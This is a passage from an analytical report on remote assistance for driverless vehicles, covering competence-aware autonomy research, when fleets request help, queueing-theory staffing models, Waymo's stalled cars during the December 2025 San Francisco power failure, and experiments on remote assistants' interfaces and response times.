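Since 2020, Shlomo Zilberstein's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and its partners have developed "competence-aware systems", which learn from people's responses how much independence suits each situation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person controls the robot manually. At the verified level, the robot needs approval before each action. At the supervised level, it acts while a person watches and can override it. At the unsupervised level, it acts without human involvement.

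The robot uses each approval, refusal, override or lack of an override to estimate how a person would respond to a given action in a given situation. Its planning software then picks an action and a level to minimize a cost function that includes the person's effort. Basich and colleagues define the system's competence as the level it would choose if it could predict the person's responses perfectly.

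The robot has to try a higher level to learn whether that level is suitable, which could be dangerous. The researchers therefore require the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid. They call this gated exploration.

In one simulated experiment, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy pedestrian crossings and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot had to learn their meanings from human feedback. At first, when it met an obstacle, it could only ask for approval to act or hand over control. It then repeated the same delivery many times, and the levels of autonomy it used changed as follows.

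| Share of actions | Start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person involved | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Person supervises | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Person approves first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person takes control | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

Requests for approval disappeared, but a person still took control for one action in eight, the same share as at the start. The robot had learned which actions needed no approval and which it should leave to a person. This took about 275 pieces of feedback, most of them early on. By then it was using the best level in almost every situation its route could lead to, and in about 90% of all situations on the campus. With random deliveries, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback and 450 trips to approach 100% in all situations.

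In another simulation, a car passed an obstacle by using the oncoming lane. The car could request approval before pulling out, but once in the oncoming lane it could no longer safely stop and wait for an answer, so a person had to supervise and take over if necessary. A remote service that only gives advice cannot take over, so it has to settle any doubt before the car pulls out.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on a simulated road map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with penalties of 10 for manual control, 2 for approval and 1 for supervision. After 100 trips, the car often avoided the town centre and the university, where it needed more help because of pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. Avoiding these areas reduced human effort but didn't make the car better at driving through the town centre. A commercial fleet's request rate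 could fall in the same way if its routing software learned to avoid difficult streets.

A simulated person who responded consistently 80% of the time had to give about twice as much feedback as one who was 90% or 100% consistent. In early tests on a prototype car, people based their decisions on details missing from the car's model, such as a vehicle waiting behind, so their sensible responses could register as random in the software. The researchers added a method that searches for the missing details. Without it, simulated cars handed control to people in situations the cars could have managed.

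The method's main weakness is that it learns what a person will allow, which may differ from what is safe. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. A remote assistant who approves everything would teach the system to act alone where it should not, even if the approvals were consistent.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, come closer to the cost rule by estimating how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would help. They trained their system on simulated missions and tested it on a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each of the 20 participants supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking objects it had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it used fixed rules, such as sending an alert after moving less than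 four centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, the trained system decided when to send alerts.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by human help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more ground than with fixed rules and interrupted people 37% less. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to ask less often and at better moments. But more than a third of its alerts still led to no useful help, and participants did not trust it more. Each person had only one robot, so no robot had to wait while the person helped another. Remote centres depend on sharing staff between vehicles, and Jiang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

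### What prompts a request in a commercial fleet

Engineers can write a trigger as a fixed rule. Cruise's cars contacted an assistant whenever they detected an emergency vehicle, however well the software understood the scene. May Mobility's vehicles need approval for choices outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. This requirement resembles the starting permissions of a competence-aware system, in which people decide, before the robot has learned anything, what it may do alone. Fixed rules produce unnecessary requests, but they are easy to audit and make sense where a mistake would be very serious.

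A trigger can also depend on how uncertain the software is. In letters to Senator Markey, Motional describes requests in "ambiguous or novel" situations, and Nuro describes them when a vehicle meets "uncertainty or unusual situations". Neither company explains how its software measures uncertainty. The software might compare an estimated chance of error with a threshold, or check a list of conditions that engineers wrote, such as cones in the road and no clear lane. Both methods would produce the same request at the misplaced cones, so an observer could not tell which one the vehicle used.

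Waymo and Cruise have both described cars requesting help early in case they need it. Such a request might come from a fixed rule, an estimate of uncertainty, or a combination of methods. For example, a trained network might detect traffic cones, an engineer might set the level of uncertainty that triggers a request, and the software might send the request before the car has to stop.

All these triggers fail if the car does not detect the problem, as with the Zoox car that drove into smoke. Chow's rule gives the best decision only when the probabilities are right, and a car that wrongly estimates p at almost zero will not ask.

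A second system could look for cars that should have asked for help. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs propose a language model in a data centre that reviews each car's planned path. It scores the need for human help from 0 (safe and efficient) to 10 (immediate danger) and explains the scene to the operator. They trained and tested the model on recorded drives, pairing what the human driver did with worse alternatives, such as accelerating towards the car in front.

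The proposal would help most when a car has perceived the scene correctly but planned badly. It would help much less with the smoke, because the data centre receives only the objects and road markings that the car's own software has identified. The model also takes 4.4 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 30 mph travels about 59 metres in that time. Operators could therefore use it to decide which cars to look at first, but could not rely on it to prevent an imminent crash.

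### What Motional's figures show

Motional provides the best public evidence that a commercial fleet's boundary for requesting help has moved. Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026, but Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions. The table assumes 100 interactions in 2022 and shows what different later totals would mean for the same amount of driving.

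| Total interactions now | Static obstacles | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 6 | 94 |
| 200 | 12 | 188 |
| 1,500 | 90 | 1,410 |

Obstacle requests would be as frequent as before only if total requests had grown fifteenfold, so Motional's cars very likely request help with obstacles much less often now. But other requests may have increased if the cars moved to busier places or engineers made the software more cautious about, for instance, pickup areas.

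In its letter, Motional attributes the change to better driving manoeuvres and says that remote sessions helped it find things to improve. In terms of the cost rule, p fell for this kind of scene. The robots in Amherst, by contrast, kept the same driving ability but learned when a person would let them use it. A company could make either change alone, by improving a manoeuvre while still requiring approval for it, or by dropping the approval because the car had never needed it.

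Motional also says that plans reviewed by its agents, together with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data" intended to reduce the need for help. The agents' answers are well suited to training because each one shows whether a particular plan was acceptable in a particular scene. But Motional does not say in the letter how many reviewed plans it has trained on, or whether they contributed to the fall in obstacle requests. Engineers could have produced the same fall by reading session logs and rewriting the lane-change software.

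Other companies describe more general uses of their records. Interiano writes that Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product and internal policies. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations to train its remote assistants. Many of Waymo's requests close before anyone answers, but they still record what the car did next, which could help engineers estimate how often it could have managed without asking.

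Training on assistants' answers also carries a risk, because wrong answers become wrong training examples unless someone checks them. A wrong answer like the one a Waymo car received in Austin affects one car at one moment, but the same mistake repeated in training data could affect the whole fleet. Random errors mostly slow the learning. Errors that many assistants share, such as a common misunderstanding of a traffic signal, are worse because the software would learn them as correct.

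### Which parts are learned, set by policy or undisclosed

The seven letters contain no example of a trigger for requesting help that a fleet learned from its help sessions. Motional's statement about training data comes closest, but it concerns driving ability and describes only a possible use of the data. Waymo says that software improvements reduced requests per mile, but doesn't say whether the cars became more capable or began to proceed with less certainty. It later changed how its cars handle unlit traffic signals in a software update after a power failure, so engineers at least decided when to change the rule for asking for help at those signals.

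Company policy clearly sets some of the rules for when a car asks for help. May Mobility decides what its vehicles may do without approval, and Cruise decided that every emergency vehicle should prompt a request. Tesla lets passengers ask for help, so some requests do not depend on the software's judgement.

None of the seven companies has disclosed the central number in the decision rule, the level of doubt at which a car sends a request. Nor have they disclosed whether that level depends on the possible harm, on how reliable assistants are with that type of scene, or on how many assistants are free. When Markey asked for the limits on remote intervention, Waymo replied that "specific system boundaries" were confidential business information. When assistants are busy, Zoox can move sessions between centres or take robotaxis out of service, which limits the wait for help without making the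 cars take more risks alone. No company told Markey that its cars become less likely to ask when the queue is long, but none ruled it out.

A company could find out why its request rate had changed by running the old and new versions of its software on the same recorded scenes. If the new version planned a better path, the car had become more capable. If it planned the same path but no longer sent a request, only its threshold for asking had changed. The test would also remove the effect of easier routes, which comparing requests per mile does not.

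## How many assistants a fleet needs: queueing theory and the San Francisco power failure

How long a car waits for an answer depends on how often the fleet's cars request help, how long each answer takes and how many assistants are on duty. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem a century ago, and researchers have since applied it to remote assistance. In their simplest models, researchers assume that cars request help independently of one another. That assumption did not hold on 20 December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco caused many Waymo cars to request help at the same time.

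### Requests as a queue

The load, or the average number of assistants at work, is the number of requests an hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. For example, 4,200 requests an hour at 48 seconds each is a load of 56. A centre with exactly 56 assistants would build up a long queue, because requests arrive unevenly and an assistant who is idle in a quiet minute cannot save that time for a busy one.

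The Erlang C formula, named after the telephone engineer who published it in 1917, gives the chance that a request has to wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that any free assistant can take any request, and that no request gives up. For m assistants and a load of a, the chance of waiting is

T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + T), where T = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

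The average wait over all requests is this chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by m − a, the number of spare assistants. As the load approaches the number of assistants, m − a approaches zero and the wait becomes very long.

The table applies the formula to 70 assistants, the number Waymo reported in February 2026. Waymo has not published its handling time, so the 48 seconds is illustrative. It falls within the 30 to 70 seconds that Cruise's figures imply for cars averaging 10 mph.

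| Requests an hour | Time assistants are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 80% | 5% | 0.2 seconds |
| 4,725 | 90% | 29% | 2 seconds |
| 5,145 | 98% | 81% | 28 seconds |
| More than 5,250 | 100% | Almost all | Grows for as long as the demand lasts |

From the first row to the third, demand rises by less than a quarter, but the average wait grows more than a hundredfold. A manager who tracked only waiting times would see almost no warning until the centre was nearly full.

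The formula also assumes that handling time is fixed and that each assistant handles one car at a time, as in the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe. Real handling times depend partly on the queue. Peng and colleagues point out that an operator who switches between vehicles needs time to work out each new scene from the beginning. However, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could handle several requests in parallel, within limits.

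### Why a large fleet needs fewer assistants per car

Random peaks in demand partly cancel out in a large fleet, because some cars usually need no help when others do. Queueing theorists call this pooling. The number of spare assistants needed grows roughly with the square root of the load, so a fleet four times as large needs only about twice as many spare assistants.

In the next table, each car needs help 2% of the time (48 seconds every 40 minutes), and the centre has just enough assistants to answer at least 99% of requests immediately.

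| Cars on the road | Load | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant | Time busy | Requests that wait if every car asks 50% more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 500 | 10 | 19 | 26 | 53% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 125 | 40 | 80% | Almost all, in a growing queue |

The largest fleet has four times as many cars per assistant as the smallest, though both use the same software and meet the same standard of service. A company can therefore improve its staffing ratio just by growing. This supports the claim by Cruise's chief executive that a larger fleet would need fewer assistants per car, and is another reason not to treat a ratio such as Waymo's or WeRide's as a measure of driving ability.

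Ten separate companies with 500 cars each would need 190 assistants in total, while one shared centre would need 125. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at the University of Michigan and Cornell, makes a similar argument for a national system modelled on air traffic control. It warns that separate company centres would need more staff and might be unable to communicate with one another.

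### What the published estimates assume

Hampshire and colleagues estimated how many remote workers US cities would need at the busiest hour if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. They assumed that each vehicle needed help once every 11,000 miles, that help took ten minutes, and that no more than one request in a thousand came when every worker was busy. New York would need 103 workers and Buffalo 13. New York had 17 times as much driving as Buffalo but would need only eight times as many workers, because pooling requests across a larger fleet reduces the staff needed per mile. Their main result was that one remote worker could replace 14,840 human drivers.

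That result depends heavily on the 11,000-mile figure, which came from companies' 2018 reports of disengagements in California. A disengagement meant that a test car's automated driving stopped because of a fault or because safety required the test driver to take over. The term did not cover every situation in which a driverless car might need advice. Ten minutes of help every 11,000 miles is about 0.05 seconds per mile. Waymo's assistants had up to 10.6 seconds available per mile in February 2026, nearly 200 times as much.

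The estimate of peak demand is also doubtful. Hampshire and colleagues assign about 17,000 disengagements to the busiest hour, which is a third of the daily total under their other assumptions. A companion paper, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), assigns only 6.1% of driving to that hour.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle were automated, with 25.3 million on the road at the daytime peak. He reasoned that requests for help should go without an immediate answer no more often than airline pilots become incapacitated, or about once in 4.3 million hours of driving. If each vehicle made one request every 397 hours, the country would need 4,074 operators if a request took one minute and 37,538 if it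 took ten. These totals include enough people to cover day and night shifts and days off.

Goodall compared the result with the 4.4 million Americans who drove for a living and concluded that remote work would replace fewer than 1% of their jobs. But if each vehicle needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute, his model gives 1.4 million operators, about a third of the number of drivers. Cruise's cars opened a session roughly twice an hour at 10 mph, although many of those sessions closed without a person's involvement. The job forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the request rate, which Goodall had to take from disengagement reports, as he acknowledged.

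His finding about reliability depends less on that rate. With five-minute requests every 397 hours, tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators. A very large pool needs only a small margin of spare staff to absorb random variation, but that margin could leave the pool short of operators if demand rises across all vehicles.

Pooling saves much less when the remote operator drives the vehicle. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven trucks. Losses from waiting rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 operators per truck. Replacing 250 truck drivers with 125 remote operators still gave a net gain of 47%, because an operator could take another truck between trips. But each operator is occupied for a whole journey, so the ratio stayed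 around one operator for every two trucks.

### When many cars ask at once

Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that blocks a road. The first car to reach it requests help, and the cars behind it soon do the same. Requests then arrive in clusters, and the simple Erlang formula underestimates how many assistants are needed. To allow for this, the researchers raised the variance of demand to four times its average. This increased New York's requirement from 102 assistants to 122 (20%) and Buffalo's from 12 to 18 (50%). Clusters of this size matter less in a big city because blockages in different places also average out.

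Daw and colleagues studied requests that each bring a larger batch of tasks, as would happen if a car that expected trouble simulated several possible futures and sent each to a different person at once, so that an answer was ready whichever one happened. They proved that, for large batches, doubling the batch size doubles the number of people needed, without the savings that pooling gives when requests only become more frequent. If every request brought 100 one-minute tasks, covering all of Los Angeles's peak traffic would take about 2,150 people, and 200 tasks would take about 4,300. Planners who treat the tasks in a batch as separate arrivals will always hire too few people.

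A batch of requests can also come from many cars that meet the same problem. In a simplified version of the model, if requests arrive in groups of n, the variance of demand is (n + 1)/2 times its average, so the fourfold variance that Hampshire and colleagues used corresponds to groups of seven. For the same average load of 100, a centre needs roughly 131 assistants to have enough people 99.9% of the time if requests arrive one by one, 162 if they arrive in groups of seven, and 256 if they arrive in groups of 50. Daw and colleagues offer this kind of approximation as a guide to intuition rather than a staffing plan.

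A city-wide failure is worse than a fallen tree because the number of cars that need help at once grows with the fleet. The centre for 50 cars in the pooling table could cope if every car requested help 50% more often, since its assistants were idle 80% of the time. The centre for 5,000 cars could not, because its load would rise to 150 and it has only 125 assistants. Its efficient staffing has removed most of its protection against a problem that affects many cars at once.

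An example with 70 assistants shows how fast a queue can form. At 48 seconds per request, they can clear 5,250 an hour. If demand rises to 1.5 times that level, 7,875 requests arrive each hour. In ten minutes the centre receives about 1,312 requests and answers 875, so about 440 cars are waiting and a new request waits five minutes for a person. If demand then drops to 4,200 an hour, the backlog takes another 25 minutes to clear, so ten minutes of excess demand causes 35 minutes of delays. The real queue would be slightly shorter, because a car already stopped in the road waiting for help does not send new requests.

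Goodall tested a sudden emergency, an imagined terrorist attack that put an extra million automated vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. During the day shift, 16% of requests had to wait, for less than a second on average. At night, 57% waited, for about eight seconds. However, a million vehicles is only about 4% of the daytime peak and 6% of the night peak, and Goodall assumed that each vehicle would ask for help as rarely as on any other day. In San Francisco, the power failure made each car ask for help more often, and the number of cars hardly mattered.

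### The power failure of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributed the resulting gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. The company gave much more detail on 30 January 2026, when it answered questions from a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission.

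According to that Waymo filing (2026), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross by themselves. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 PM, the company began recalling cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.

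Confirmation requests rose far above normal at about 5 PM, and assistants took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and tried to park its cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Others noticed problems earlier. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that a resident complained to the city's 311 line soon after 2:30 PM about a Waymo stopped at a dark signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. One stalled car fits Waymo's claim of no notable trouble, but it was an early case of the failure that later spread. At 5:46 PM, nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling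 of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor's texts continued for three hours. Suspending a taxi service stops new trips, but cars already on the street still have to get through the same intersections.

Waymo told the commission that its cars recognised dead signals "in the vast majority of situations" that day. This can be true even if the remote centre was overwhelmed. Suppose 500 cars each reached a dark signal every two minutes and asked for help at one in ten. They would send 1,500 requests an hour, which would keep 20 assistants busy if each request took 48 seconds. If 70 assistants were on duty and already busy 80% of the time, the number needed would rise from 56 to 76, and the queue would grow. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants were working or how many requests they received.

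The power failure may also have increased agents' work per request. Waymo says that most requests normally close before an agent answers, but that cars asking for confirmation at the dark signals waited until they got it. If four out of five requests normally close by themselves and none do in a power failure, the same number of requests creates five times as much work. Slow answers could then have led to more requests by leaving cars in the way of others, which would meet more confusing intersections and ask for more help. Waymo describes the congestion but does not say whether it increased the number of requests.

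### How many of the stops came from dark signals

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes and, by the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with someone retrieving it. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data at a conference with the commission on 9 January, the day Axios published *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later chose to disclose the figures for this event only.

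The cars averaged nearly two such stops each, and together they stood still for at least 53 hours. The total was probably much higher, because this figure counts each stop as two minutes, the minimum. Few of the cars were broken, since 96% eventually drove on, but that percentage does not measure how long they blocked the street. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo declined to give those durations at a city hearing on 2 March 2026.

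Published accounts disagree on some of the counts. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it has mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's percentage exactly. The California State Assembly's briefing paper states that the cars "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot", but this cannot be true of the cars that people had to retrieve.

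Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops do not indicate its effect on traffic because some had other causes, such as erratic drivers, a congested merge or a queue behind another vehicle. It also says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed its assistant. This is a fair objection to blaming every stop on a dark signal, since Waymo's fleet must have some stops this long on an ordinary Saturday and a power failure creates traffic jams for everyone.

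However, the argument does not justify dismissing the number. Waymo itself says that a surge in requests delayed its answers and left cars standing at intersections, which added to the congestion. Some of the stops it attributes to traffic may therefore have happened behind other Waymo cars. The company could estimate the effect by comparing the stops with those on the same streets a week earlier, or by counting how many began before and after the 5 PM surge. It has the data for both comparisons but has not published either, and it still treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential.

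### What happened to the emergency services

City dispatchers called Waymo's separate line for firefighters and police 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management told the March hearing (reported in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed this hotline, which made it less useful when emergency crews needed it.

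According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials also showed video of buses stuck behind the cars. In its January filing, Waymo said it could not speculate about the responders' experience and knew of two cases in which responders had moved a car. By March it had apologised for the disruption and agreed with the city that it relied too much on emergency crews to clear its vehicles.

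These delays matter more than the average wait. A centre that answered requests in the order they arrived would make a car blocking an ambulance wait behind hundreds of cars that were merely late. Peng and colleagues propose sorting requests by urgency, which moves the delay to cars that can wait more safely but does not reduce the total amount of work. Waymo said at the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

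### What Waymo changed

The January filing describes two technical remedies. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The alert helps because the queue grows every minute. With 70 assistants and demand at 1.5 times their capacity, each minute before staff respond adds about 44 cars to the queue. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. How much the alert helps depends on what staff do next.

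Marking a region addresses the cause more directly. On a normal day, a single signal that looks dark may be working but hidden from the car's cameras, so the car has reason to request help. If the car has been told that the whole district has lost power, a dark signal is expected, and there is less reason to request help. Under the cost rule, the extra information reduces the chance of a mistake when the car acts alone. The remedy depends on someone drawing the boundary correctly and quickly, because the car must still detect any signal inside the marked area that is working or comes back on.

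Waymo also pointed to a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call, and it told the March hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training. It declined to say how many operators it had relative to the size of its fleet or when it would have more capacity. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so it makes sense to reduce the number of requests, but the reduction covers only requests caused by dead traffic signals. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, August 2026) reported that the cars kept meeting unexpected situations they were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 cities.

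People worry most about an earthquake, which could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. Fortune (2025) quotes a warning that one would leave "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road." More assistants or a blackout map would not help a car that had lost its connection.

### Later mass stoppages

Two large stoppages in 2026 had different causes from the San Francisco power failure. One was the system failure in Wuhan on 31 March, which stopped more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an Oddity Central article that cites the city's traffic police. That figure is slightly higher than Caixin Global's count. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

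Queueing theory still applies to the recovery, even if extra assistants could not have got these cars moving, because a hundred stranded cars mean a hundred calls from passengers and a hundred visits by field staff, all at once.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio in San Francisco after the fireworks, and some ran out of charge. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an incident registry, notes that some needed towing and that Waymo blamed the congestion. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Better advice could not have helped a car with an empty battery, but sending it away from the crowd earlier might have.

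Roadside crews were the scarce resource that night, and they take far longer to handle a car than an assistant takes to handle a request. If ten crews each need 45 minutes to reach and remove a car, they clear about 13 an hour, so 40 stranded cars take three hours. One assistant who spends 48 seconds on each request could answer 40 of them in 32 minutes. A company that plans staffing only for its remote centre can therefore answer every request promptly and still leave cars in the road.

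## Experiments on people who assist vehicles remotely

The time an assistant spends on each request depends on how quickly they can understand an unfamiliar scene, what kind of answer the car needs and how many other cars are waiting. Queueing models take this time as given, but researchers have started to measure how these factors affect it, mostly with volunteers at simulated workstations.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

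A remote assistant who is called when a car reaches a row of misplaced traffic cones hasn't been watching the road up to that point, as a driver would have. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for noticing what is in a scene, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that a person who joins remotely will probably have less of it than a driver in the car, because video conveys little of the motion, sound and timing that a driver experiences. But the assistant may have information the driver lacks, from the car's sensors or from the rest of the fleet.

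In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues asked ten people to watch eight driving videos and, each time a video stopped, to describe what was happening and what could happen next. The study catalogued what people notice on a screen but did not measure how quickly they notice it.

*Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (Walocha, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Braunschweig in which 37 people handled requests at a workstation with seven screens. All had the technical qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor. On average, they took six to seven seconds to start on a request. In total, they needed 32 seconds to clear a car to drive through a puddle, 51 seconds to guide one around a parked vehicle using the oncoming lane, and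 50 seconds to choose a new route when a road was closed. The starting time is only a rough guide to how long they took to understand the scene, because people can begin a task while they are still working out what is happening.

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, describes an experiment in Karlsruhe in which 18 people viewed six street scenes filmed on a rainy day. They responded to each scene in three ways: pressing one of three buttons to classify an obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object, drawing a path around it with a pen, and tapping a series of waypoints. The buttons took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and waypoints 36, but the differences were not statistically significant.

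Pressing a button takes a second or two, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds looking at the scene and deciding. If so, a faster way to enter the answer would save only a few seconds, and showing the assistant what led up to the request might save more. However, no real traffic was waiting behind the car, and some participants may have watched much of the film before answering. They also saw the same six scenes in all three rounds and became faster as they went on.

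The Braunschweig times fall within the 30 to 70 seconds that Cruise's figures imply for an average session at 10 mph. They are much longer than Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds", but that average includes simple questions, such as whether a car is occupied, and Waymo's agents are trained for the type of request they answer.

Participants in different studies disagreed about what information an assistant needs. All 18 participants in Karlsruhe gave the front view the highest possible score for relevance, 7 out of 7. The side mirrors averaged 5, the map 1.7 and information about passengers 1.2. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) tested a tablet interface on 14 people experienced with remotely operated vehicles. Six asked for an all-round view in some situations, and five wanted to explore the map. One praised the display of earlier road signs because an operator arrives in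 the scene "from nowhere". The low scores for the map and passenger information in Karlsruhe are probably due to the scenes, which could be solved mostly by looking ahead, whereas turning a car around also requires a view behind it.

Showing everything at once can also hide important information. Three of Tener and Lanir's experts said the video was so dominant that an operator might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) had nine experts rate how useful 57 kinds of information were at each stage of a remote session. Then 36 people online compared a display that stayed the same throughout with one that hid some items while the car drove itself. They guided the car by clicking on photographs of a 50-metre stretch of street, then rated each display's usability and said which they preferred. Neither the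 ratings nor the preferences show which display would help an assistant understand a scene sooner.

### Choosing a path, drawing one or driving

*Trajectory Guidance* (2024) compared setting a path for a vehicle with driving it remotely, in a trial with passengers on board. Setting a path took longer overall because the operator first had to place six or seven waypoints to cover about 60 metres, while a remote driver could set off at once. Once the path was set, the vehicle took 51 seconds to follow it, about 10% less than under remote driving, even though the paths were longer.

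The effect on staffing depends on whether the operator must watch the vehicle follow the path. The following estimate uses the 36 seconds that people in Karlsruhe took to set waypoints.

| | Time until the vehicle is through | Operator's time if free to leave | Operator's time if required to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 57 seconds | Cannot leave | 57 seconds |
| Setting a path | 87 seconds | 36 seconds | 87 seconds |

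Setting a path saves more than a third of the operator's time if the operator can then move on to another vehicle, but takes about 50% more time if the operator cannot. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that this makes it unclear whether high-level guidance saves time. Shi and colleagues would require the operator to keep watching when the operator's input takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, so guidance would save the least labour in those cases.

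Time is one reason to prefer guidance, and another is that the car keeps control of steering and braking. Tener and Lanir's experts worked through three scenes (police blocking a road, a merge into heavy traffic and an obstacle in the lane) by choosing commands such as "Bypass from Left". All but one thought this was a realistic and desirable way to control a vehicle. But four preferred a steering wheel and pedals at the busy junction, and one estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten.

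Two features of the test may have favoured the steering wheel. Most of the experts had learned to operate army ground vehicles with a wheel and pedals, and the prototype consisted of 175 still screens, which could not show how fast other vehicles were approaching. The test also did not expose participants to the difficulty of driving through a delayed video link, and no participant performed the same task with both the wheel and the prototype.

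Five of the experts wanted a clearer version of the "Progress Slowly" command. It was not obvious whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop, or keep going until the next command. An assistant who presses such a button repeatedly to edge into traffic is nearly driving the car remotely, but with less precise controls.

*Introducing ROADS* compares three kinds of guidance. In a simulation, 23 people with no experience of remote operation guided cars past motorway road works. They chose from paths that the car proposed, clicked waypoints, or drew the path with a mouse.

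| | Choose a proposed path | Click waypoints | Draw the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs needed per car at the normal zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload, on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Index of distance from lane centre (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Choosing a proposed path did best on every measure, and participants preferred it. They ranked drawing last, whereas the Karlsruhe participants liked waypoints least. The equipment may explain the difference. The Karlsruhe participants drew one path around one obstacle with a pen on a touchscreen, while those in ROADS had to drag a mouse at least ten times per car at the normal zoom. Neither experiment therefore shows whether drawing or waypoints is better in general.

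Both experiments suggest that people find a request easier when they have less to enter. In Karlsruhe, workload was also lowest for the method with the least input, the three buttons. But that advantage depends on the car offering useful options, and the simulation in ROADS always included at least one suitable path. If a car mistakes the open lane for the closed one, it may not propose a path through the open lane, and the assistant then needs a way to draw or describe one. ROADS recommends proposed paths as the default, with waypoints as a backup.

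### Serving several cars at once

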